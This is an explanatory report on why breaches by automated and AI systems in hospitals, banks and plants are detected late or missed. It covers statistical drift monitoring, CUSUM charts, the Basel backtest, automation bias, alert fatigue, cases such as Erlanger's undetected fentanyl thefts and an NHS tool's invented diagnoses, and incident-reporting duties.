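The North American blackout of 14 August 2003 is a well-documented case of operators relying on software that had stopped working, though it did not involve AI. FirstEnergy, an Ohio electricity company, used fixed-rule software to alert its control room staff when equipment failed or a reading passed its limit. Shortly after 2:14 p.m., this alarm software failed. The operators received no warning that the alarms had stopped, according to the joint US-Canadian task force that investigated the blackout. They took the lack of alarms to mean that nothing was wrong.

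Between 3:05 and 3:41 p.m., three of the company's high-voltage lines shut down after touching overgrown trees. Outside callers reported signs of trouble, but the operators discounted the early calls because their own system showed nothing wrong. Technicians had restarted a failed computer at 3:08 without checking with the operators that the alarms were working again. At 3:42, nearly an hour and a half after the alarms failed, an operator told the technicians that something was seriously wrong with the system. By about 4:13, the failure had spread through parts of eight US states and Ontario, and about 50 million people had lost power.

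The operators were part of the control loop and relied on the alarms to judge the grid's condition. Like the controller in the waterworks, they made decisions that fit an incorrect estimate. The case can't show how often AI would fail in a control room, but an AI system meant to warn of trouble could stop giving warnings in the same way.

### Why there are so few public cases from plants

One possible reason is that few plants let AI control equipment directly. CISA and its partners mostly describe models that analyse data, predict faults or advise staff. A model that only recommends replacing a bearing can't push a turbine past its maximum speed, even if it's wrong.

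Independent safety equipment may also stop a process before anyone gets hurt. If an AI controller let the pressure in a boiler climb too high, a separate device might shut the boiler down, and the plant's records might list the event as a high-pressure shutdown. No count of AI failures would then include it, even though the controller had exceeded its operating limits.

Finally, operators may know of breaches they have not disclosed. Other people's cameras, such as those on buses, can record Waymo's cars on public streets, but a factory's control data usually stay with its owner. Even the owner may not know that AI was involved, because some equipment now comes with AI built in. The agencies urge operators to make suppliers explain where it is. They also recommend that plants log an AI system's actions under its own identity. Otherwise, an engineer who finds a dangerous command in the logs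 may not be able to tell whether it came from the AI, an ordinary controller or a colleague.

These explanations could all be true, and the public evidence doesn't show how much each contributes. A plant with good records could check what its AI systems had commanded or recommended in the minutes before each emergency shutdown. If many shutdowns followed AI commands, that would suggest the AI had been breaching its limits and the safety equipment had kept the breaches from being noticed. Finding none would be reassuring only if the AI had been controlling part of the plant.

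## Why statistical monitoring finds breaches late or not at all

Hospitals and banks that monitor a deployed model usually compare recent data with a baseline. They choose a measure, such as the average age of applicants or the share of sepsis cases the model caught. The baseline might be the data used to build the model, or the model's results at validation. An alarm rule sets how far the recent data may differ from the baseline before someone investigates.

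Any of these choices can hide a breach. A hospital that measures only average accuracy can miss a failure in a small group, like the one in Mount Sinai's evening appointments. If it always compares results with the previous month's, a slow decline may never set off an alarm, because each month looks much like the last. Setting the alarm threshold high enough to avoid false alarms also delays real ones.

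### The population stability index

Banks often can't wait for outcomes before checking a credit model. Lenders usually count a customer as in default after three missed payments in a 12-month cycle, according to *A critical review of existing and new population stability testing procedures* (du Pisanie, Budde and colleagues, 2023). A bank that takes on 100 customers, each with a predicted 5% chance of default, therefore waits a year to learn whether about five of them default. In the meantime, it can check whether its current customers resemble those in the data used to build the model.

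The most common measure for this is the population stability index (PSI). The bank divides customers into groups, called bins, and compares each bin's current share with its share when the bank built the model:

PSI = the sum, over all bins, of (actual share − expected share) × ln(actual share ÷ expected share)

Here ln is the natural logarithm. A bin whose share hasn't changed adds zero. A bin that has grown or shrunk adds a positive amount, because the difference and the logarithm are either both positive or both negative. For example, a bank might sort its applicants by income:

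| Income | Expected share | Actual share | Contribution to PSI |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | 0.5 | 0.4 | −0.1 × −0.223 = 0.022 |
| Middle | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0 |
| Low | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.1 × 0.405 = 0.041 |
| Total | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.063 |

Banks often monitor credit models with the population stability index, which measures how far the mix of applicants has moved from the mix the model was developed on. They customarily investigate when the index reaches 0.1 and treat 0.25 as a major shift. Suppose the mix changes from 50% high-income, 30% middle-income and 20% low-income applicants to 40%, 30% and 30%. The index is then 0.063, which triggers no alarm even though the share of low-income applicants has grown by half. If 2% of high-income, 4% of middle-income and 10% of low-income borrowers default, the overall default rate rises from 4.2% to 5.0%.

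If the bank has 1,000 applicants, the shift is also far too large to be chance, and a test of statistical significance would flag it. But for a lender with a million applicants, the same test would flag a change from 50% to 50.2% in one bin, which probably doesn't matter. Du Pisanie and colleagues point out that critics object both to customary alarm levels, which are hard to justify statistically, and to significance tests on very large samples.

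### Stable inputs and falling accuracy

A high index doesn't show that a model has become less accurate. The model in the example uses income, so it predicts a higher risk for the additional low-income applicants. If it predicts that 5.0% of all borrowers will default and 5.0% do, it is still working, though the bank may not want so many risky loans.

Accuracy can also fall while the index stays at zero. If the three income groups keep their original shares but higher interest rates double the default rate in each, the model still predicts 4.2%, while 8.4% of borrowers default. Du Pisanie and colleagues describe the same problem in models that predict which overdue customers will repay.

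A bank that monitors only the average predicted risk can miss a change in the kind of customer its model is scoring. For example, applicants might have lower incomes but longer credit histories, and the two changes can cancel each other out, so the average stays the same.

Inputs can also shift for reasons unrelated to customers' finances. Du Pisanie and colleagues give the example of a model that treats more than two credit enquiries in two months as a sign of high risk. If a new lender checks the whole population for a marketing campaign, everyone gains an enquiry and many people look riskier than they are. The index doesn't show whether customers have really changed, so someone has to find the cause, as Clalit's investigators did when they traced a shift in blood-test results to a new kit.

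### How long a fall in accuracy takes to detect

A hospital can measure a model's accuracy directly only if it knows which patients developed the condition. Suppose a sepsis model's sensitivity, the share of true cases it catches, has fallen from 80% at validation to 70%. It now misses three cases in ten, on average, instead of two. But a model that still had 80% sensitivity would miss three or more of any ten cases about a third of the time, so ten cases are too few to tell whether sensitivity has fallen.

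The number of cases needed depends on how much error the hospital will accept. Suppose it accepts a 5% chance of a false alarm and wants an 80% chance of detecting the fall. In the standard formula, these choices correspond to the numbers 1.645 and 0.842:

Cases needed = [(1.645 × √(0.8 × 0.2) + 0.842 × √(0.7 × 0.3)) ÷ (0.8 − 0.7)]² ≈ 109

A hospital with ten sepsis cases a day would need 11 days to collect 109 cases, and one with a single case a day would need over three months. Scoring more patients without sepsis doesn't help, because they don't show how many true cases the model misses. Even after 109 cases, either hospital would have a one-in-five chance of missing the fall in the share of cases the model catches.

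Smaller falls take much longer to detect. Detecting a fall from 80% to 75% takes about 420 cases, which is six weeks at ten cases a day or nearly 14 months at one a day. Falls that affect only a small group of patients also take longer to detect. If one sepsis case in twenty is a child, the hospital with ten cases a day needs 218 days to detect a ten-point fall among children, and by then the model may have failed many of them.

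The hospital also has to wait for each outcome. Doctors may confirm sepsis within days, but if a model predicts hospital admissions over the coming year, the hospital can't check all of its predictions until that year is over. If the model's accuracy falls in January, the hospital won't have full results for that month's predictions until the following January.

Accuracy also fluctuates in real use, which makes a small decline harder to recognise. *A framework for safe, ethical, and trustworthy AI deployment and integration*, a review of the literature on hospital AI, cites a COVID-19 diagnostic model with an AUC of about 0.70 over its first 19 weeks of use. When researchers divided that time into four periods, the AUC varied between 0.66 and 0.74. This could be drift or chance, and which is more likely depends partly on how many cases each period contained.

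### Cumulative-sum charts

A hospital can use a cumulative-sum (CUSUM) chart to test the model without waiting for a full batch of 109 cases. The chart plots a running total that rises when the model does badly and falls when it does well. The total never goes below zero, so a long period of good results can't offset a later decline.

For the sepsis model, a simple version adds 3 for each case the model misses and subtracts 1 for each case it catches. At 80% sensitivity, ten cases typically add 6 and subtract 8, so the total tends to fall back to zero. At 70%, ten cases typically add 9 and subtract 7, so the total climbs until it reaches the alarm level.

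The weights come from comparing the two sensitivities. A miss is 1.5 times as likely at 70% as at 80%, and a catch is 0.875 times as likely. The logarithms of these ratios are about 0.41 and −0.13, which gives weights of roughly 3 to −1. Bourazas (2026) explains in *Statistical Process Control* that a chart tuned this way has the shortest average delay for the chosen shift among all charts with the same rate of false alarms.

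The next table compares the chart with a test repeated on batches of 109 cases. The figures are averages calculated for this example, assuming the fall happens at the start of a batch and when the running total is zero.

| Method | Cases until alarm, fall to 70% | Cases until alarm, fall to 50% | Cases between false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test every 109 cases | 136 | 109 | about 2,200 |
| CUSUM, alarm at 30 | 118 | 30 | about 2,650 |
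| CUSUM, alarm at 20 | 70 | 20 | about 550 |

With the alarm level at 30, the chart detects a fall to 70% only slightly sooner than the batch test, but it detects a fall to 50% in less than a third of the time the batch test takes. Lowering the level to 20 shortens both delays but produces nearly five times as many false alarms, or about one every eight weeks at ten cases a day. A hospital that monitored 50 models at this level would have a false alarm to investigate almost every day.

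*KAISEN* (2026), a paper on auditing clinical risk models, found a similar trade-off when it tested CUSUM charts on models for 16 diseases, with three runs per disease and an artificial shift in each run. At the most sensitive setting, the charts detected 41 of the 48 shifts but raised 59 false alarms. At the least sensitive, they raised 11 false alarms but detected only 38 shifts and took longer to do so. Even the most sensitive setting missed seven shifts, and a hospital, unlike the researchers, would not know whether or when a shift had occurred.

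A chart also has to be tuned to a particular size of drop. A hospital that sets its chart's weights for a 30-point drop in sensitivity will be slow to detect a 10-point drop. In *CGR-CUSUM*, a paper on monitoring medical procedures, Gomon, Nelissen and Putter (2022) warn that poorly chosen settings can cause both false alarms and long delays. They developed a chart that doesn't require users to specify the size of the change in advance.

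Another option is to start the running total halfway to the alarm level. In an example from the statistics software company SigmaXL, this cut the average detection delay from 10.4 observations to 6.4 but also shortened the average gap between false alarms from 465 to 430. The head start helps only with problems that are present when the chart begins, so it suits the days after a new release or a supplier's update.

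### When treatment hides the outcome

Outcomes can be misleading even when they arrive quickly. A sepsis alert is meant to make doctors act. If they prevent sepsis, the hospital's records show an alert with no sepsis after it, so a correct alert looks like a false one.

Suppose a model flags 100 patients, 50 of whom would go into septic shock without extra treatment. Doctors treat 80 of the 100, including 40 of those 50, and prevent shock in 30. The hospital then records 20 cases of shock, so only 20% of the alerts appear correct, although 50% were. If doctors come to trust the model and treat all 100 patients with the same success rate, the apparent figure drops to about 13%. The hospital's monitoring would show a decline even though the model hadn't changed and the alerts were helping more patients.

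When a prediction changes the outcome it predicts, researchers call the effect performativity. *Designing monitoring strategies for deployed machine learning algorithms* (2023) explains that this effect biases standard measures such as AUC and accuracy unless analysts adjust for how likely each patient was to receive treatment.

One adjustment gives more weight to untreated patients, whose outcomes still show what happens without treatment. In the example, doctors left 20 flagged patients untreated and 10 of them went into shock, which gives the correct figure of 50%. In practice, doctors treat some kinds of patients more often than others, so the weights differ. If doctors leave only one in ten patients of a certain kind untreated, each untreated patient of that kind counts as ten.

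The adjustment fails if doctors treat every patient of a certain kind, because then there are no untreated patients to represent them. It also fails if doctors rely on something the records don't contain. A nurse may notice that a patient looks grey and call a doctor, so the patients left untreated are healthier than their records suggest. The adjusted figure would still make the model look worse than it is.

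*Monitoring machine learning (ML)-based risk prediction algorithms* (2022) proposes a way to monitor a model without estimating each patient's chance of treatment. Its example is a sepsis model that predicts the risk of septic shock under standard care alone. Analysts look only at patients who received standard care, and compare outcomes among those with similar predicted risks. If the model gave a group a 30% risk, about 30% of them should develop shock, whatever share of similar patients received extra treatment. The method works only under certain assumptions about how doctors decide whom to treat, and a hospital may not be able to check those assumptions.

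A randomised trial avoids those assumptions. *Performance metrics for intervention-triggering prediction models do not reflect an expected reduction* (2020) describes a design in which staff receive alerts for one group of patients, the hospital suppresses them for another, and the difference in outcomes is the effect of the alerts. But a hospital that believes its alerts save lives will be reluctant to suppress them indefinitely, so a trial is better suited to evaluating a model once than to monitoring it for years. The Boston study of Epic's second sepsis model avoided the same assumptions by hiding the scores from clinicians, which is easier before the alerts go live.

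Alerts can also make a model look more accurate than it is, and they may have done so in the multi-hospital study of that model. A hospital therefore can't assume that the model's measured accuracy is too low.

When a credit model leads a bank to refuse a loan, the bank never finds out whether the applicant would have repaid it. If the model wrongly rejects a whole group of good borrowers, those rejections produce no defaults and leave no record that they were mistakes.

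### The Basel backtest

Banks' value-at-risk models are unusual because regulators have published the error rates of the test used to monitor them. The Basel Committee on Banking Supervision sets international standards for bank regulation. Under its rules, a bank looks back over the past 250 trading days, about a year, and counts the days on which it lost more than its 99% one-day value at risk. An accurate model should produce two or three of these days, called exceptions, a year.

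Zero to four exceptions put the model in the green zone, five to nine in the amber zone, and ten or more in the red zone. The more exceptions there are above four, the more capital the bank generally has to hold. The Basel Committee's *Guidance on use of the internal models approach* gives the chances that models of different quality will land in each zone:

| True exception rate | Green | Amber | Red |
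|---|---|---|---|
| 1% (accurate model) | 89.2% | 10.8% | 0.0% |
| 2% | 43.9% | 53.1% | 3.0% |
| 3% | 12.8% | 65.1% | 22.1% |
| 5% | 0.5% | 19.0% | 80.5% |

A model with twice the permitted exception rate has about a 44% chance of staying in the green zone for the year. Lowering the amber threshold from five exceptions to three would cut that chance to about 12%, but nearly half of accurate models would then fall in amber or red. The committee introduced the three zones because no single threshold gave acceptably low rates of both errors.

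The missed errors can be large. The Basel Committee's *Supervisory framework for the use of "backtesting"* (1996) shows that, if daily results follow a normal distribution, an accurate value at risk is nearly 25% higher than the figure from a model with a 3% exception rate. Such a model could report $9 million when the true figure was about $11.2 million. If the limit were $10 million, the bank would breach it every day, and the yearly test would have a 13% chance of raising no concern.

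The one-year window also delays detection. If an accurate model suddenly breaks and its exception rate doubles to 2%, the count three months later still includes nine months of results from before the break. It averages only about 3.1 exceptions, up from 2.5, and takes a full year to reach an average of five.

The published chances also assume that an exception on one day doesn't make another more likely the next, but losses often cluster in a crisis. A bank could lose more than its value at risk on four days in one week and still be in the green zone.

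Fees that a bank earns during the day can also offset its trading losses and hide a faulty model. The current rules therefore require banks to count exceptions twice, once using their actual results and once using the results they would have had if their positions had not changed since the previous evening. The higher count determines the zone.

When the committee introduced the backtest in 1996, it acknowledged that such tests have limited power to distinguish accurate models from inaccurate ones. It still considered a clear but imperfect standard better than relying purely on judgement.

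### How many hospitals and banks monitor their models

*Hospital Trends in the Use, Evaluation, and Governance of Predictive AI, 2023-2024* (Chang, Owusu-Mensah and colleagues, 2025) reports that 71% of US hospitals surveyed in 2024 used predictive AI connected to their electronic records. Of those users, 79% said they had evaluated or monitored models after introducing them, but only 58% had done so for all or most of their models.

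Another 18% said they didn't know. The survey went to the person who knew most about each hospital's information technology, typically its chief information officer. At these hospitals, then, either nobody was monitoring the models or that person didn't know about the monitoring. Three quarters of hospitals said that more than one group was accountable for evaluating predictive AI, and a quarter named four.

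These figures probably overstate how much monitoring hospitals do. Only 51% of hospitals responded, and although Chang and colleagues weighted the results to compensate, hospitals that neglect monitoring may have been less willing to answer. The question also covered any evaluation after launch, so a hospital that checked a model once could give the same answer as one that tracks it every day.

*Managing a "responsibility vacuum" in AI monitoring and governance in healthcare* reports from interviews that most institutions relied on improvised monitoring methods. A senior informatics doctor at a large academic hospital recalled that about five years earlier "we weren't monitoring anything," and that staff then decided to check at least once a year. If a model's accuracy falls at a random time, a yearly check will find the problem after six months on average. The hospital with ten sepsis cases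 a day could have collected enough evidence in 11 days.

Many hospitals also lack the records that monitoring requires. Noori and colleagues found no widely adopted standard for recording each use of a medical AI model. Their own system, MedLog, stores a model's version, inputs and output each time the model runs, and staff can add the patient's outcome later. At Bern's university hospital, clinicians had complained about alarms that an intensive care model raised soon after admission, and the team used the records to measure the problem. They found that 16.5% of the model's alarms came within an hour of admission. Alarms in that hour were about as frequent for patients who stayed stable as for those who later deteriorated, so the hospital stopped sending them to doctors.

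Less is publicly known about monitoring at banks. Regulators require banks that use their own market-risk models to backtest them, and du Pisanie and colleagues describe regular stability checks as normal practice for credit models. Neither fact shows how many banks monitor their newer AI systems, or how well.

The most recent British survey, the Bank of England and Financial Conduct Authority's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2026), covers 196 firms, of which 86% use AI. Outside suppliers provide 53% of the systems that firms consider most important, according to Lewis Silkin's *Key Lessons From The Bank Of England And FCA's 2026 Survey* (2026). This could make monitoring difficult, because a firm that rents a model may not have the data used to build it. The firm would need that data to work out the expected shares for a stability index. It could use its first months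 with the model as a baseline instead, but would then miss any mismatch that was there from the start.

In Legal 500's *AI In Financial Services* (2026), 80% of the 105 firms that answered the full survey had deployed AI agents, though few gave them broad autonomy. The report cautions that the results describe only those firms, not the whole sector.

Agents and language models are harder to monitor statistically because they do many different tasks, often with no single outcome to count. In late 2025, several firms told the Bank of England that their usual validation methods, which rely on understanding how a model turns inputs into outputs, would not be adequate as these systems spread. Some suggested putting more effort into testing and monitoring outcomes, according to the Bank's *Summary of AI roundtables* (2026).

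*Towards Multi-Method Evaluation of AI in Health* (Montgomery-Taylor, Subramaniam et al., 2026) argues that complaints and reports of serious harm are unlikely to be enough for monitoring generative AI in health care. Google employs most of the team and sells such systems, so this admission goes against the company's interest. The paper recommends combining automated grading of a model's answers with expert review, but notes that patients' data are often divided between organisations. A developer may therefore see that its model's answers have changed but be unable to find out what happened to the patients.

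## Why warnings and human review fail

A warning prevents harm only if the monitor raises it, someone reads it, and that person believes it and can act. At Knight Capital, warning emails went out, but staff didn't read them. Warnings can also fail earlier, when the monitoring software misses the problem, or later, when people see the problem and carry on.

### Stolen fentanyl at Erlanger

Erlanger Baroness, a hospital in Chattanooga, Tennessee, uses AI software called Sentri7 to detect staff who steal drugs. Such programs compare the records of electronic medicine cabinets with patients' charts. Suppose a nurse takes 250 micrograms of fentanyl, a powerful painkiller, from the cabinet for an operation. If the chart shows that the patient received 150 and the nurse threw away 50, then 50 are missing and the software should raise an alert. But if the nurse claims to have thrown away 100 and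 keeps them, the comparison finds nothing missing.

Between March and June 2025, a nurse anaesthetist at Erlanger stole fentanyl left over from operations, once or twice a week at first and daily by the end. The thefts went undetected for about four months. Colleagues caught him through his behaviour rather than the drug records, when they noticed him slurring his words and swaying with his eyes closed around 30 June. He failed a drug test, lost his job and later admitted the thefts to state investigators.

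CBS News' *At a Tennessee hospital, a nurse stole fentanyl and AI missed it* drew wide attention to a disciplinary order from the Tennessee Board of Nursing. According to the order, the hospital audited the nurse's records and found about five instances in which the Sentri7 software had not flagged missing drugs, along with other inconsistencies it should have flagged. At least some of the thefts had therefore left traces in the data.

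The order is an official finding, but it concerns the nurse, who signed it to settle the case. Its only explanation of why the software gave no alert is that Sentri7 was in its "initial learning phase" at the hospital. Wolters Kluwer, which sells Sentri7, would not discuss Erlanger but said it remained confident in its software. One of its executives, speaking generally, said there is no learning phase because the company trains the software on nine to 12 months of past data when a hospital installs it. Erlanger prepared a statement but never released it.

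Terri Vidals, a specialist in preventing drug theft, questioned whether Erlanger had made a mistake in using the software, since spotting this kind of theft is the software's most basic task. Jacob Smith, the pharmacist in charge of drug security at Johns Hopkins Medicine, had a different theory. In his experience, such software works well in emergency rooms and intensive care but less well in operating rooms, where staff dispense and record drugs differently. Neither had evidence from inside the hospital. In either case, the hospital could not tell from a lack of alerts whether a department had no thefts or the software had missed them.

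In an earlier study, from 2022, the software searched two years of data from ten hospitals for 22 nurses known to have stolen drugs. It found all of them, from one week to 18 months sooner than people had. CBS News notes that the study's main author worked for the company that owned the software at the time. A larger problem is that the test included only thieves whom the hospitals had eventually caught, so it can't measure how often the software misses thefts that people also miss.

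A hospital could check for this by adding fake discrepancies to a test copy of each department's records and counting how many the software flags. Infobae, an Argentine news site, reports that Smith advises against relying on the software to catch every sign of theft.

### An invented diagnosis in a London patient's record

In 2025 a healthy man in his mid-twenties received an invitation to a diabetic eye screening in London, although he didn't have diabetes. At a routine blood test the next day, a nurse questioned the diagnosis, and they looked through his notes together.

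They found a summary written by Annie, an AI tool from Anima Health that helps doctors' practices process incoming documents. Nolan (2025) describes the records in the original news report, *UK health service AI tool generated a set of false diagnoses*. The man had been to hospital with severe tonsillitis, but the summary didn't mention it and instead listed chest pain, probable heart disease, type 2 diabetes, and medicines with doses. It also named the source of the document as "Health Hospital" on "456 Care Road" in "Health City".

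The practice had a person checking these summaries. Matthew Noble, a doctor speaking for the National Health Service (NHS), said the reviewer had spotted the mistake and begun correcting it, but was distracted and saved the original version. He called it a "one-off case of human error" and said that a person must review every document before the practice files it.

The reviewer noticed the error, which is the step people usually worry about, but then saved the false draft because the software made that as easy as saving the corrected one. Another NHS employee told Nolan that such slips are fairly inevitable if a system produces completely inaccurate summaries. The facts fit both one person's lapse, which the practice might address by reminding staff to be careful, and a process that relied on nobody ever being interrupted, which needed a second check. Even a simple program could have looked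 up the hospital's address and found that it didn't exist.

Noble's account comes from the health service itself, and Anima Health did not answer questions. The records are better evidence because Nolan reviewed them, but they don't show how often Annie makes such errors or how many of them its reviewers correct.

Most errors will be less obvious than a hospital in Health City. The Next Web's *AI scribes are getting drug names and diagnoses wrong in NHS records* reports on another patient in England, whose test result read "null demyelination", meaning no sign of a type of nerve damage that underlies multiple sclerosis. The AI tool that wrote the notes left out "null", so the patient was told the opposite. A reviewer who read only the note would have had no reason to doubt it. Healthwatch England, the official patient watchdog, found that patients are often the ones who notice these mistakes.

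### The London Whale

JPMorgan Chase's 2012 losses are a well-documented case of people seeing breaches and explaining them away, though they did not involve AI. The bank's Chief Investment Office lost at least $6.2 billion on credit derivatives, contracts whose value depends on how likely companies are to default. People at other firms called one of its London traders the "London Whale" because his positions were so large.

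A US Senate subcommittee found that JPMorgan's Chief Investment Office breached its risk limits and advisory levels more than 330 times in the first four months of 2012 (*JPMorgan Chase Whale Trades*, 2013). The bank's monitoring system recorded these breaches and reported them to traders, risk staff and managers, who mostly ignored them or ended them by raising the limit.

In January the office's trades pushed the whole bank over its value-at-risk limit, and managers approved a temporary increase. At the end of the month the office adopted a new model that cut its measured value at risk from $132 million to $66 million. This ended the breach even though the traders had not reduced their positions, and they went on to make them much larger.

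In its own 2013 review, JPMorgan found an error in a spreadsheet behind the new model. To measure how much a price had moved, the spreadsheet should have divided the change by the average of the old and new values, but it divided by their sum. If a price rises from 100 to 110, the change is 10 and the average is 105, which gives 9.5%. Dividing by the sum, 210, gives 4.8%. The error made the market look about half as volatile as it was.

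A firm should examine a new model more closely if it lowers the risk estimate enough to bring the firm back within its limit than if it raises the estimate, because the firm has a reason to want the lower one. The new model may still be a real improvement. JPMorgan could also have run the old and new models side by side for a few months and kept the old limit in force until it understood why they disagreed.

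### Automation bias in trials with doctors

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's advice without checking it, even when the advice is wrong. Psychologists have studied it for decades in aviation and medicine. According to *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* (2026), a 2010 review by Parasuraman and Manzey attributed the bias to how people divide their limited attention. They give less of it to a task that a machine seems to be handling.

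A randomised trial in Pakistan between June and August 2025 tested whether training protects doctors from automation bias. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, a preprint, reports on 44 doctors who had each completed a 20-hour course on using language models and judging their output. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult or ignore ChatGPT-4o's recommendations. Half of the doctors got unaltered recommendations. For the other half, the researchers planted errors in the recommendations for three of the cases.

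Reviewers who didn't know which group a doctor belonged to scored the answers. Doctors given unaltered advice averaged 84.9%, while those given advice with planted errors averaged 73.3%. After statistical adjustment, the gap was 14 percentage points (95% confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). The top diagnosis was right in 90.5% of cases with unaltered advice and 76.1% with planted errors.

These averages cover all six cases, although only three contained errors. If both groups did equally well on the other three, the gap on the flawed cases was about 23 points. The trial had no group working without AI, so some of this gap may come from missing out on good advice rather than from automation bias. If doctors on their own would have scored 75% on the flawed cases, about 10 of the 23 points would come from missing out on good advice and 13 from being misled.

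*AI Consilium* (2026) describes an experiment by Jabbour and colleagues in which systematically biased AI recommendations lowered clinicians' accuracy. Showing the clinicians a visual explanation of each recommendation did not remove the effect.

Two studies of pathologists give very different figures for how often doctors give up a correct judgement. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), experts estimated whether the share of tumour cells in a sample was above or below 25%, then saw an AI estimate and could revise their own. In 560 assessments, they switched to the AI's side of the threshold 67 times. They corrected a mistake in 29 of these cases and abandoned a right answer in 38, or about 7% of all assessments. Time pressure didn't make them abandon right answers more often, but it seemed to make the resulting errors larger.

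*A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026) found that pathologists adopted a wrong AI answer and did worse as a result in 12 of 5,264 observations, or 0.2%. But the AI was wrong in only 120 of those observations, so the rate when it was wrong was 10%. The overall rate is low mostly because the model was usually right. It would rise if the model became less accurate, which is when a hospital most needs its doctors to disagree with the model.

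Doctors may not recognise the bias in themselves. *Do I Trust the AI?* (2026) found that physicians were sceptical of language models that gave answers without showing their evidence, and concluded that physicians were unlikely to adopt such answers in high-risk situations. Even sincere scepticism may not protect them, because a language model can justify a wrong answer as fluently as a right one.

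Better presentation helps somewhat. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* describes a later trial in which 72 doctors with AI training diagnosed six cases using advice from ChatGPT-5.1. The advice again contained planted errors in three cases. Half the doctors also saw the model's accuracy on benchmark tests and a traffic-light signal for each case, based on ratings from three other language models. This group scored 7.6 percentage points higher than the other half, with a confidence interval of 1.4 to 13.9.

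The traffic light may work less well in practice. The researchers wrote the errors into the advice, so three other models had a good chance of spotting them. When a language model makes its own mistake on a difficult case, models trained on similar text may make the same one, and the light would then show green.

Both trials used written cases, so the doctors couldn't examine a patient or ask a colleague. Half of the advice they received was wrong, far more than a hospital would tolerate. Such frequent errors might have made the doctors more suspicious than they would be at work, in which case the trials understate the problem.

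### Alert fatigue

The more familiar danger with alerts is that people dismiss them. Staff who receive many unhelpful warnings stop giving each one proper attention, a problem known as alert fatigue. *Overriding of Drug Safety Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry* (van der Sijs et al., 2006) reviewed earlier studies and found that clinicians overrode 49% to 96% of drug-safety alerts. These alerts typically warn of an allergy, a high dose or two drugs that shouldn't be taken together, and most come from fixed-rule software.

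Doctors may have good reason to override a drug alert, such as when a patient has taken the same two drugs safely for years, so a high override rate doesn't prove that they are careless. In *Overrides of medication-related clinical decision support alerts in outpatients*, Nanji and colleagues (2014) found that clinicians overrode 53% of about 157,000 alerts. The researchers judged roughly half of a sample of these overrides appropriate, which implies that clinicians wrongly dismissed about a quarter of all the alerts. The figures are old and come from drug orders, so they can't be applied directly to a learned model, but they show why a hospital should count wrongly dismissed alerts separately from the rest.

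At Michigan, the Epic model flagged about eight patients for each one with sepsis. If each assessment takes ten minutes, staff would spend 80 minutes per case found. At the Boston-area hospitals, which had 24 false alerts for every true one, they would spend more than four hours. A nurse who skips some of these alerts to care for other patients may be making a sensible choice each time, but will eventually miss a patient who has sepsis.

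Raising the alert threshold gives staff fewer alerts to review, but they miss more cases. Hospitals can sometimes avoid this trade-off by removing uninformative alerts, as Bern's university hospital did with the alarms in the first hour after admission. Making alerts harder to ignore is less promising when there are many. People learn to click through pop-ups, and in 2022 a Citigroup trader dismissed a series of them before a mistaken order reached the market.

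People trust the machine too much in automation bias and too little in alert fatigue. In both cases, a busy person does whatever takes the least effort, which is usually to accept a draft or close an alert.

### What human review can and can't do

Companies and regulators often describe a "human in the loop", a person who checks a system's output before it takes effect, as a safeguard. The effect of such a check can be written simply:

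Errors that get through = number of outputs × share that are wrong × share of wrong outputs the reviewer misses

Suppose a medical practice processes 1,000 documents a week, the AI makes a serious error in 2% of them, and the reviewer misses one error in ten. The review cuts the number of errors reaching patients' records from 20 a week to two. Now suppose the supplier improves the AI so that it makes serious errors in only 0.5% of documents. The reviewer, who now rarely finds anything wrong, starts to skim and misses four errors in ten. Two errors a week still reach patients' records, so patients are no safer, though the practice has fewer corrections to make.

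The number of errors a reviewer misses depends first on how much time they have. Anima Health advertises that its products save health workers hours a day. But if it takes three minutes to read a hospital letter and one to read the AI summary, checking 100 summaries against their letters takes nearly seven hours, while reading only the summaries takes less than two. Checking properly would therefore use up much of the time saved. *AI Consilium* describes a trial with a similar result, in which doctors using GPT-4 made better decisions about patients' care but took longer.

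Reviewers also need information that doesn't come from the system they are checking. The colleagues who found the problem at Erlanger could see the nurse swaying, and the nurse who found the problem in London could ask the patient whether he had diabetes. A reviewer who has only the AI's summary can judge whether it is plausible but not whether it is true. Asking the reviewer a direct question isn't enough either. Waymo's remote assistant answered "No" when asked about a school bus with its signals on.

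A person who finds an error also needs the authority to act on it. *AI Comes for Nursing* (Wells and Park, 2026) describes Susan, a fictional nurse based on the experiences of real nurses. She spends a week looking for anyone at her hospital with the power to override its AI scheduling system, and ends up working a shift she had asked not to work. Her story illustrates the problem but doesn't show how common it is. Authority alone isn't enough either, since JPMorgan's managers had it and used it to raise the limit.

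An organisation can measure whether its reviewers have what they need by planting errors, as the researchers did in the trials. A practice might add 20 false summaries a month to the review queue, with a safeguard to keep them out of real patients' records. If the reviewers catch 19 of 20 on quiet mornings and 11 of 20 on busy afternoons, the practice needs more staff in the afternoon or fewer documents per person.

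## How breaches are reported and counted

A company or hospital that discovers a breach does not always have to tell anyone outside. Most reporting duties apply only when there has been harm or a fault likely to cause it. Official records therefore miss many harmless breaches and include many events that were not breaches.

### Who has to report what

In the United States, a medical device manufacturer must report to the FDA when it learns that its device may have caused or contributed to a death or serious injury. It must also report a malfunction that would likely do so if it happened again. Hospitals have narrower duties. The table combines the deadlines in the FDA's *Mandatory Reporting Requirements* with the deadlines for automated driving crashes described in a 2026 Federal Register notice.

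| Who reports | What | To whom | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Device manufacturer | Deaths, serious injuries and dangerous malfunctions | FDA | 30 calendar days |
| Device manufacturer | Events that need action to prevent substantial harm to the public | FDA | 5 working days |
| Hospital | Deaths that a device may have caused | FDA and manufacturer | 10 working days |
| Hospital | Serious injuries that a device may have caused | Manufacturer (FDA if unknown) | 10 working days |
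| Hospital | Malfunctions without death or serious injury | No duty | None |
| Carmaker or operator | More serious crashes | NHTSA | 5 calendar days |
| Carmaker or operator | Other crashes of cars with an automated driving system | NHTSA | Monthly |

These deadlines run from the day the manufacturer, hospital or carmaker learns of the event. If a device gives wrong readings for two years before its manufacturer finds out, a report filed 30 days later is on time. A hospital that notices an AI tool's wrong answers before they hurt anyone does not have to report them to the FDA. It can do so voluntarily, as can doctors and patients.

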